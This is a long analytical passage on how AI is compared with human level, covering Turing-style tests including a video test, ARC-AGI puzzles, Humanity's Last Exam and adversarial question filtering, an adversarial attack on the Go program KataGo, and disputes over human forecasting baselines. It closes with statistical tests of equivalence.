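### Adding a voice and a face

People's 73 per cent accuracy with speech suggests that a voice gives judges clues that text does not. A face should help them even more, so a result from October 2026 is surprising. Tavus, an AI video company in San Francisco, had 54 people each hold a one-minute video call with its new system, Griffin-Lite. *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that 26 of them, or 48 per cent, afterwards believed they had been talking to a real person. The company's previous system had convinced 2.4 per cent.

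Tavus described this as the first pass of a "video Turing test". The improvement is striking, but the 48 per cent is not comparable with the same score in Jones and Bergen's test, where judges had to choose between a person and a machine. People in the Tavus test met one caller and said what they thought it was. If they would have accepted a real caller as human 95 per cent of the time, a system that convinces 48 per cent is still easy to tell from a person. The reported result includes no comparison with real callers.

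In a minute, a judge could barely exchange greetings and ask one or two questions, and Griffin-Lite still responded more slowly than people do. But the test does show that video alone no longer exposes a machine immediately. This matters for Barnett's test, which allows conversations in any medium.

### Would better judges have caught them?

The evidence on whether expertise helps judges is mixed. Jones and Bergen asked their judges how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer predicted accuracy in the five-minute or fifteen-minute tests. But the judges were students and online workers rating their own knowledge, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may not know how to make one fail.

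Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts to judge finished answers. The experts were better than other people at recognising machine answers and about equally good at recognising human ones. If that advantage carries over to live questioning, it should be larger there because experts can also target known weaknesses, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Practice with feedback might improve judges. Zhang and colleagues told some judges after each practice trial whether they had been right, then tested them again. In the gaze task, accuracy rose from 57.5 to 62 per cent, but none of the gains was statistically significant. The judges had only a few practice trials, so longer training might still help.

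Temtsin and colleagues excluded members of the computer science and philosophy departments because Turing had said in 1952 that the judge "should not be expert" about machines. A test with expert judges is therefore stricter than the one Turing had in mind, and a machine could pass his version and fail Barnett's without either result being wrong.

### How far the experiments are from the strict test

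| Experiment | Length | Judges | Human foils | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | 5 or 15 minutes | Students and online workers | Asked to seem human | Judges preferred GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 to people |
| Temtsin and colleagues | No limit, 14 minutes on average | Non-experts, by design | Asked to help the judge | Judges exposed GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games |
| Zhang and colleagues, live version | Up to 20 exchanges | Participants assigned at random | Answered questions, or imitated a machine | Judges always exposed GPT-3.5 |
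| Tavus | 1 minute | 54 people | None reported | 48 per cent took the machine for a person |

None of these experiments lasted close to two hours, and none had expert judges ask questions live. The human foils usually had instructions to seem human but little incentive to try hard. Jones and Bergen gave participants course credit or payment for taking part. They list rewards for good performance, expert judges, and tests of an hour or more as subjects for future research.

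A machine that passes a fifteen-minute test could fail a two-hour one. Suppose that it has a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away in each exchange. A fifteen-minute conversation in Jones and Bergen's experiment had about eleven exchanges, so the machine would give itself away in about 10 per cent of conversations, which would hardly affect its overall results. A two-hour conversation at the same pace would have 88 exchanges, raising that share to about 59 per cent.

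Real machines don't give themselves away at a constant rate. The chance could rise as a conversation goes on, because a model might contradict something it said an hour earlier about its invented childhood. It could also fall, because a judge who has found nothing suspicious after an hour might run out of ideas. We can't tell from the experiments so far which effect is stronger. Even the untimed games help little, since their judges usually decided within 15 minutes and were nearly always right.

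Motivated foils could matter as much as time. Jones and Bergen suggest that their human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played the persona. Foils who stood to win money by seeming human would presumably try something similar. Current models are much stronger than those in the table and might pass even under these harder conditions, but their performance in short chats with strangers is poor evidence either way.

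### Intelligence or humanlikeness?

Benjamin Bergen, the cognitive scientist who ran the San Diego experiments with Cameron Jones, thinks passing is now weaker evidence of intelligence than Turing expected. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," he said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, so a correct answer no longer suggests that a human wrote it. Bergen said the models won by making the sort of mistakes people make.

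His own data support him. GPT-4o with the plain prompt did no better than ELIZA, although ELIZA only matches keywords and GPT-4o can write essays and computer programs. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score without making it more capable. Judges mostly explained their verdicts by mentioning style, such as a typing error, or how the conversation flowed. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from judges who noticed that a participant didn't know something an AI would know.

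Some of the judges who chose ELIZA did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were comparing it with the polite chatbots they knew, which helped a program that could barely hold a conversation. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a participant fits the judge's idea of a human, or fails to fit the judge's idea of an AI. Those ideas change, so the persona that worked in 2025 may start to expose machines if judges learn that chatbots use slang and typing errors to seem human.

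Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap between ability and imitation. The captioning model GIT scored higher than BLIP on standard measures of caption quality, but judges found BLIP's captions harder to tell from a person's. A machine that mistakes a half-hidden dog for a wolf is wrong, but it still imitates people well if they make the same mistake.

Intelligence still contributes something to passing. Jones and Bergen point out that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than the real person beside it, and that surface tricks alone can't achieve this in most games. ELIZA couldn't have used the persona prompt, because a model has to understand the character and stay in it while a stranger asks unpredictable questions. So passing seems to require a certain level of ability, but ability beyond that doesn't help much.

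Some researchers would stop comparing AI with people. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes an article in *Science* that argues against judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. That argument would rule out both Anthony's exam and Turing's game, although the exam avoids Bergen's complaint because it gives no marks for seeming human.

Bergen's complaint also depends on how the organisers prompt the machine. He said that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". That requires a model to think about what a judge expects and plan its behaviour accordingly, which is closer to what most people mean by intelligence. The plain prompt tests this better than the persona does, because it gives the model the goal without telling it how to reach it. GPT-4.5 failed that version of the test, scoring 36 per cent, and Jones and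 Bergen did not try it on GPT-5.

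## What do questions chosen to defeat AI reveal?

Most judges in live conversation tests chat more than they probe for weaknesses, so they can miss some that a determined searcher would find. Some researchers propose testing AI by searching for tasks that are easy for humans and hard for machines. By their standard, AI reaches human level when people can no longer find such tasks.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, proposed in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) that AGI will have arrived when it is "simply impossible" to devise tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI".

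Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had already described a similar test in a 2023 podcast interview with Patel, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. In Legg's version, a machine first has to match people on a broad set of tests. Other people then "take an adversarial approach" and look for things that people "can clearly, typically do" but the machine can't. If they find nothing, Legg would conclude that AGI has probably arrived. He accepted that a gap might still exist, but thought it would make no practical difference if nobody could find it with some effort.

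### How hard did people look?

A parity exam gives a result after two hours, while the search for questions that defeat AI has no natural end. One convincing example is enough to show a gap, but failing to find one doesn't rule a gap out, because other people, or the same people with more time or access, might still find one.

If a machine fails at one in every 1,000 tasks that people find easy, testers who try 100 such tasks at random have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. If they try 3,000, the chance drops to 5 per cent. Skilled testers should do better than this because they can follow up small mistakes, but they may all try the same few kinds of task.

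According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, Legg later called for teams to spend months looking for a system's weak points, with full access to every detail of the system. Anthony's interviewers have one afternoon, and perhaps no chance to practise on the machine first, so a machine could pass their exam easily and still fail Legg's test.

Neither Chollet nor Legg specified how many failures would show that a system is not AGI. Read literally, Chollet's criterion would allow one odd task to postpone the recognition of AGI indefinitely. Legg's "typically" at least excludes tasks that only a few people can do.

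### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, comes closest to running this search as a continuing project. Its puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge. In the first version, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to turn every enclosed hole yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

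AI systems took five years to do well on the first version. The program that won a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of possible rules, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 5 per cent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. The larger run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people about $5. Chollet still didn't think o3 was AGI, because it failed some puzzles that people find straightforward. He thought it might score below 30 per cent on the next version.

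ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with rules that take several steps to apply. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24 per cent. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6 per cent by February 2026, at a cost of $13.62 per puzzle. They still saw the drop in scores from the first version to the second as a sign of "fundamental limitations" in combining rules, partly because smaller systems with limited computing power continued to do badly.

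That argument soon became dated. The winning contest entry in December 2026 scored 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the winning programs can all run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard using an open model on four graphics processors. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and a further step checked and revised their answers.

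The foundation launched the third version, a set of 135 small games, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. The leading models scored 0.1 to 0.5 per cent at launch, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent in one set-up six months later.

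| Version | Task | Human results | Early AI scores | Best AI scores by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | Online workers averaged 64% on the public test puzzles | 20% (2020 contest) | Over 96% |
| 2 (March 2025) | The same, with rules of several steps | Individuals averaged 60% | 24% (2025 contest) | 91% |
| 3 (March 2026) | Discover a game's rules and goal by playing | People won 42% of their attempts at the public games | 0.5% | 81% in the standard set-up, 100% with an adapter |

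The human and AI figures in the last row measure different things. The human figure is the share of attempts that ended in a complete win. The AI scores also depend on how many moves the machine took, and they come from harder games that the foundation keeps private.

### How easy are the easy tasks?

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game won it. A typical person would not necessarily win them all.

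ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 members of the public and gives full results for the 25 public games. Players won 145 of 342 attempts at these games, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried the easiest game won it, but only two of the 14 who tried the hardest did. ARC Prize made the private games harder, so people presumably win them less often.

Requiring only two winners out of ten people also lets some very hard games through. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of winning a game, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least two will win it and the game will count as solvable by humans. Few people would call such a game easy, so an AI system's failure to solve it would be poor evidence of the gap Chollet had in mind.

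The foundation scores machines more strictly. For each level a machine completes, it divides the number of moves a typical successful human player took by the number the machine took, and squares the result. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. A LessWrong user, momom2, called the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen measures that would guarantee that gap.

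The criticism of the human figure is fair, but the squaring can't explain the low AI scores at launch. The foundation stops a machine once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so any level it completes earns at least 4 per cent. A model that finished every level as slowly as the rules allow would score 4 per cent overall. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, so it completed at most about an eighth of the levels and failed the rest, counting later levels for more as the foundation does.

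### What the machine could remember

Some of the gap came from the way the foundation ran the models. In its standard set-up, a model can carry notes from one move to the next but loses the rest of its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test of GPT-5.6 with two settings that let the model keep that reasoning and condense its history once it grew too long. GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had won it.

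The difference remains large for newer models:

| Model | Standard set-up | With an adapter that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2 per cent.

The adapter scores seem to be the better guide to whether a machine can do what people do here, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. Nobody would test a person by wiping their memory after every move. The standard scores are more useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. The standard scores also rose from under 1 per cent to over 80 per cent in nine months, so better memory can't explain all the progress.

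The foundation has good reason to be wary of extra software, because the people who write it can build in their own solutions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes software that researchers built after seeing three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The second game was also the hardest for people, with two winners out of 14. An adapter that only preserves the model's own reasoning, however, contains no advice about how to win.

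GPT-6 Astra now does better than most people on the levels themselves. It used fewer moves than the median person who completed the level on 96 per cent of them.

### Expert questions and everyday traps

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) takes the opposite approach to ARC-AGI, with questions that only specialists could hope to answer. To reject the easier ones, Phan and colleagues tested each submitted question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts reached human reviewers, who cut them to a final set of 2,500.

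In early 2025, GPT-4o scored about 3 per cent on the finished exam and o1 about 9 per cent. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5 per cent without tools, and models have become much stronger since.

This exam measures models' progress in expert knowledge and reasoning. Low scores on it never showed the kind of gap Chollet and Legg wanted people to look for, because almost everyone would fail it, and even a professor would struggle outside their own field. A machine could also earn full marks and still misread a simple diagram.

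BrainBench, from March 2026, is closer to Chollet's idea because it consists of everyday reasoning traps. But it has no formal human baseline, so nobody knows how often people would fall for them. A question can look easy to someone who already knows the answer. In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005), the psychologist Shane Frederick reported results from 3,428 people, mostly students, who answered three short trick questions. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A third of the participants got all three wrong, and only 17 per cent got all three right.

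A model that scored 70 per cent on a set like that would be well ahead of most people. BrainBench can show that a model makes a certain kind of mistake and whether the next model still makes it, but a group of people would have to take the same test before it could show that the model is below human level.

### Keeping only the questions a model missed

Adversarial filtering, the method behind Humanity's Last Exam, can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose a model has an 80 per cent chance of answering any of 1,000 questions correctly, and its mistakes are purely random. It misses about 200, and a researcher keeps only those. The model's score on the new set is 0 per cent by construction, but if it tries again it will get about 160 right, or 80 per cent, because these questions are no harder for it than the others.

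Suppose a second model is as good as the first but played no part in the filtering. It would score 80 per cent on the 200 questions on its first attempt. If the researcher published the first model's original answers beside the second model's, two equally good models would appear to be 80 points apart.

Real mistakes are only partly random. At the other extreme, the model might always answer the same 800 questions correctly and always miss the same 200, in which case it would score 0 again. In between, it might always answer 700 correctly, get another 200 right half the time, and never get the last 100. Its average is still 80 per cent and it still misses about 200, but on a second try it gets 50 of those right, or 25 per cent. In general, if p is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, its expected score on a second try is

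average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of (1 − p)

with both averages taken over all the original questions. Running the filtering model again is therefore a cheap way to find out how much of the apparent gap was bad luck.

Using several models reduces the problem. If five models each had an independent 80 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, all five would miss only about three questions in 10,000. Most of the thousands of questions that every model got wrong in the filter for Humanity's Last Exam must therefore have been hard for them. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that luck still played some part, and warned that small rises in scores from near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

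A stricter filter also increases the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. If 20 of the original 1,000 questions have this fault, a good model will usually be marked wrong on them for giving the right answer. The model that is right 80 per cent of the time misses 196 of the 980 sound questions and perhaps all 20 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. If a stricter filter leaves only 80 sound questions and the same 20 faulty ones, the share rises to 20 per cent.

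Something like this probably happened to Humanity's Last Exam. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29 per cent of the official answers. Someone who answered those questions correctly would lose marks, so errors in the official answers may account for part of the gap between a model's score and 100 per cent.

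In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang and colleagues tested whether filtering treats models unfairly by filtering existing language tests with 18 different models in turn. Filtering with a stronger model made the tests harder for every model, but the models' ranking could change depending on which one had done the filtering. The filtered tests also contained too many questions on which human annotators disagreed on the answer. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately.

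A test whose questions were filtered using certain models can be useful for tracking later models, but it is a bad way to compare those later models with the ones used for filtering.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Go programs are the clearest case of machines that are far better than people on average but still have a weakness people can exploit. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. Programs have been stronger than the best human players since about 2017.

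In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it was a weak player that human amateurs could easily beat. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo behaved as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it.

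The same trick worked against other leading programs, and people could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's normal opponents don't try to build such positions, so the weakness had almost no effect on its rating, and an average over ordinary games would never have revealed it. The adversary found it by playing a vast number of games against a fixed copy of the program.

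The weakness was difficult to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: a version of KataGo that had already been trained on examples of the trap, another that they trained through repeated rounds against new adversaries, and a third program that they built with a different kind of neural network. Some of these resisted the original attack, but a new adversary trained against each program won most of its games, usually with another variation on the ring.

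Go should have been a favourable case for the defenders because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and the programs started out far stronger than human players. A general-purpose AI system has far more places where a weakness could go unnoticed.

### Do people have blind spots too?

People also make predictable mistakes. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to have different lengths because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look different after you measure them. A machine that measures pixels wouldn't make that mistake.

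The closest human parallel to the Go experiment is *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan. They trained a program to imitate how people make choices, then trained an adversary against the imitation. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes gave a reward. The adversary had to assign both options the same number of rewards, but it controlled when each reward became available. Its timing led real people to favour the target option.

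That is a milder failure than losing nearly every game to a bad player. Human Go players also notice the ring being surrounded, so the trick doesn't work on them. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody can copy a Go champion, stop the copy from learning, and play millions of games against it to find a mistake. A champion who lost to a strange trick would also be ready for it after a game or two, while KataGo couldn't adjust until somebody retrained it.

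This is a problem for Legg's stricter version of the criterion. Teams with months and complete access might well find a weakness in any mind, including a human one. A fair rule would count only weaknesses that matter at tasks people normally do, or would compare the machine with people who had faced an equally thorough search. Under the first rule, KataGo's mistake would still count against it, because seeing that a large group of stones is in danger is a basic part of playing Go.

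### When the gap closes, and when it doesn't

A rising score on an old set of questions may mean that the models have become more capable, or that their developers trained them on similar questions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that such training took place for the first two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles. Those puzzles use numbers to stand for colours, and Gemini 3 named the right colours in its reasoning although the testers hadn't told it the code. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its answers with a program, and learn from the successful attempts.

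The results on the third version are harder to dismiss. The foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones. A model that wins nearly all of them in fewer moves than most successful human players has therefore learned something that carries over to new games, though it may not carry over to other kinds of tasks.

How long each version lasted is more informative than any single score. AI systems took five years to do well on the first, about eleven months on the second and less than six months on the third. The designers have had to work harder, and for the third version they set up their own game studio and tested candidate games on members of the public several times a week. It is still possible to create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so Chollet's criterion has not been met, but these tasks have become expensive to make and go out of date quickly.

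Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require creating new ideas. It is unclear whether ordinary people will still find these tasks easy. If most people can't do them, AI failures will provide little evidence about the gap that Chollet described.

Repeated failure on newly written questions is strong evidence that a machine lacks an ability if ordinary people do well on the same questions and the machine fails again on a second attempt with its memory intact. It is not evidence that the machine is weak overall. KataGo lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat, but it would still have won almost every game against a professional who didn't know that opponent's trick.

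## Which humans set the human level?

A question that a machine can't answer shows a gap between machines and people only if people can answer it, and some people can answer far more questions than others. "Human level" might mean the level of a typical adult, a graduate student outside their own field, a specialist, the best of many specialists, or a team. A machine can be above some of these levels and below the rest.

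The machine in the worked parity exam got 5 of the 10 physics questions right. Suppose a typical adult would get 1.

| Who answers the ten physics questions | Correct answers | The machine, with 5, is |
|---|---|---|
| A typical adult | 1 | Ahead |
| The maths student | 3 | Ahead |
| The physics student | 8 | Behind |
| The best of ten such physics students | Almost always 9 or 10 | Further behind |

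The last row makes specialists look better than they are, because the top score in a group partly reflects luck. If ten students take a ten-question test and each has an 80 per cent chance of getting any question right, at least one will get full marks about two times in three, even though all ten are equally able.

A team can do even better. On the full 30-question exam, the machine scored 15 and each student scored 14. If the students had worked together, each answering the questions in their own field, they would have scored 24. Anthony's rules forbid collaboration, so a machine could pass his exam and still do much worse than three scientists who can talk to each other.

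### The same people under different conditions

A group's score also depends on how researchers test it. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people questions about images from ten existing benchmarks. When participants saw an image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question, they got 67 per cent right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81 per cent right. Thirteen of the 20 AI models in the study beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

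Human scores also depended on the screen. One of the benchmarks, V*, asks about tiny details in large images, and its creators had reported human accuracy of 99 per cent. Kang and colleagues' participants, who couldn't zoom in, averaged 61 per cent at best on a sample of its questions, even though they had only two answers to choose from. A model that scored 80 per cent would be well below the first group and well above the second.

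Participants' effort can also reverse a comparison. Suppose 100 online workers take a test with four options per question. Eighty of them try and get 90 per cent right, while the other 20 click at random to collect their fee and get 25 per cent. The average is 77 per cent, so a machine that scores 85 per cent beats the human average but does worse than the people who tried. Paying for correct answers, or removing careless participants, would put the humans ahead. Practice raises a similar problem, because developers may spend weeks adjusting a model's instructions for a task that the human participants are seeing for the first time.

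The usual advice is to test people and machines under the same conditions and report any differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to state how many people took part and describe any important differences between the human test and the machine's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and justify whatever they use instead. Reports on image benchmarks often omit such details. Kang and colleagues checked 101 of them and found that 52 gave no human score, another 28 gave one without the number of participants, and only one mentioned a time limit.

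Researchers can also easily give only one side the chance to discuss its answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety proposals was better, then measured how well AI models agreed with them. It estimated human agreement at 77 per cent, against 60 per cent for Claude Fable 5. But the researchers had discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the models had not been able to. A reply on LessWrong confirmed that human agreement was no better than chance before the discussion. Fable 5 might have looked as good as a researcher who hadn't yet spoken to the others.

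### The superforecaster dispute

Superforecasters are people with a record of very accurate predictions, and the company Good Judgment sells their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with AI systems on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. Half of a forecaster's overall score comes from "market questions", taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and half from "dataset questions" about regularly published figures such as share prices.

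In July 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten argued that the best people and the best bots were "too close to clearly tell apart". Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute tested the assumption that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually reject such an assumption only when the p-value is below 0.05. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions,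 which the institute considered the better test of humanlike judgment.

The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relied on a statistical extrapolation that "grows less reliable over time". It also said that the results could shift as more questions resolved, and that the uncertainty ranges overlapped so much that the evidence fitted parity better than an AI lead.

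Good Judgment replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human scores were a snapshot from July 2024, when superforecasters had worked largely alone and done little updating. They normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and Good Judgment cited randomised trials in which teams beat individuals. It also suspected that AI systems were copying the market prices they were shown, since forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute confirming that the newer systems and the superforecasters had no questions in common.

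An independent reanalysis, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), shows how little human data there was. Thirty-nine superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 521 of their dataset questions had resolved, but only 57 of their market questions, which determined half of their overall score.

The institute compares forecasters who answered different market questions by measuring each against the market. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on their questions and the market averaged 0.1003, which put them 0.0173 ahead. Cassi's system answered a different, later set of questions and was 0.0220 ahead of the market on those.

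Dominus's figures weaken two of the objections. Adjusting for the mix of easy and hard questions changed the superforecasters' lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Copying the price can't explain Cassi's position either, because a forecaster who simply repeated it would rank below both Cassi and the superforecasters, who could also see the price. Most systems did worse than that, with 442 of the 527 forecasters scoring significantly worse than the price they were shown.

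The effect of using older human scores is harder to assess, and it may not favour the machines. If bots that bet on hundreds of markets have made prices more accurate since 2024, beating the market by a given amount is harder now than it was for the superforecasters.

Good Judgment's best complaint is that the superforecasters worked alone, but it omits that the institute compared each AI system with the median of their forecasts, not with a typical superforecaster. Suppose three people give an event chances of 90, 70 and 20 per cent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, an average of about 0.25, but their median forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had therefore made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model.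 The 2024 baseline is probably more accurate than one superforecaster but less accurate than a team whose members discuss their forecasts.

The institute doesn't seem to have published a reply. It had promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be out as of early December.

### A live contest

Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh, and noted that the site's professional forecasters had led AI models "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. The next results, from the spring 2026 contest, were much closer, as Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

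Ten professionals and the bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answered during the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see what the professionals had said. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

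On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. The average in spring was −1.25. The bots would get that score if, for example, they gave the actual outcome a 79 per cent chance and the professionals gave it 80 per cent. The table also uses earlier figures from *AI forecasting in 2026* and the latest from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

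| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% range | Significant lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | – | No |

This contest avoids the main faults of the ForecastBench comparison because both sides answer the same questions in the same week and the people can confer. It doesn't settle the original dispute, since Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, as Hatch points out.

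The summer results also depend on whether one compares teams or individuals. The two teams scored almost the same, but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Perhaps each professional had already gained from reading the others' forecasts, while the bots gained only when Metaculus combined theirs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote in November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions. That claim fits the team results in this contest, but not the results of the best individuals.

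### The best expert or a typical adult

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets a much higher human standard, the best attempt by an expert. It measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results on eight AI research problems. The model or human expert describes each experiment, and the same coding agent carries it out, with up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The benchmark then compares how much of that computing time the model and the best expert attempt need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37.

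The baseline for each problem is the best result from the few experts who tried it, not from all 24 who were recruited. At least two experts tried each problem, and the average was about three if each expert tried only one. A model as good as a typical expert would beat the best of three about a quarter of the time. If all 24 had tried every problem, it would beat the best of them only 4 per cent of the time. The baseline also combines the best results on eight problems, so it may be better than any one person could manage across all eight.

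Jaffe and Sherburn gave the experts good conditions, paying them to spend between 4 and 16 hours reading about the relevant field beforehand. However, the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now would. Opus 5.5 therefore beat experts who lacked that help. Each attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a laboratory could run the model 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result.

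Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind would instead use ordinary adults with a secondary education, because many real tasks need knowledge people gain through formal education. They also considered comparing machines with the highest human score, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

Neither group would work well in the other's test. Most adults couldn't begin TasteVal's problems, so almost any competent model would score near the 99th percentile against them. On a simple memory task, comparing a machine with the best of several specialists would reveal little about whether it can remember what most people can. TasteVal's baseline is useful for judging whether AI could speed up a research laboratory, and DeepMind's for judging whether a machine lacks an ability that most adults have.

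### When "no difference" means equality

Researchers may find no significant difference between two groups because the groups are nearly equal, or because the study was too small to detect the difference. To show that the groups are equivalent, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they are willing to treat as unimportant. They then calculate the range of true differences consistent with the data. If the whole range lies inside the margin, they can call the groups equivalent.

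Suppose the margin is five percentage points, and people and a machine each answer a random selection of questions:

| Questions each | People | Machine | 95% range for the machine | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 60% | 44 points worse to 14 better | No | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 75% | 74% | 3.7 points worse to 1.7 better | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 75% | 74% | 1.9 to 0.1 points worse | Yes | Yes |

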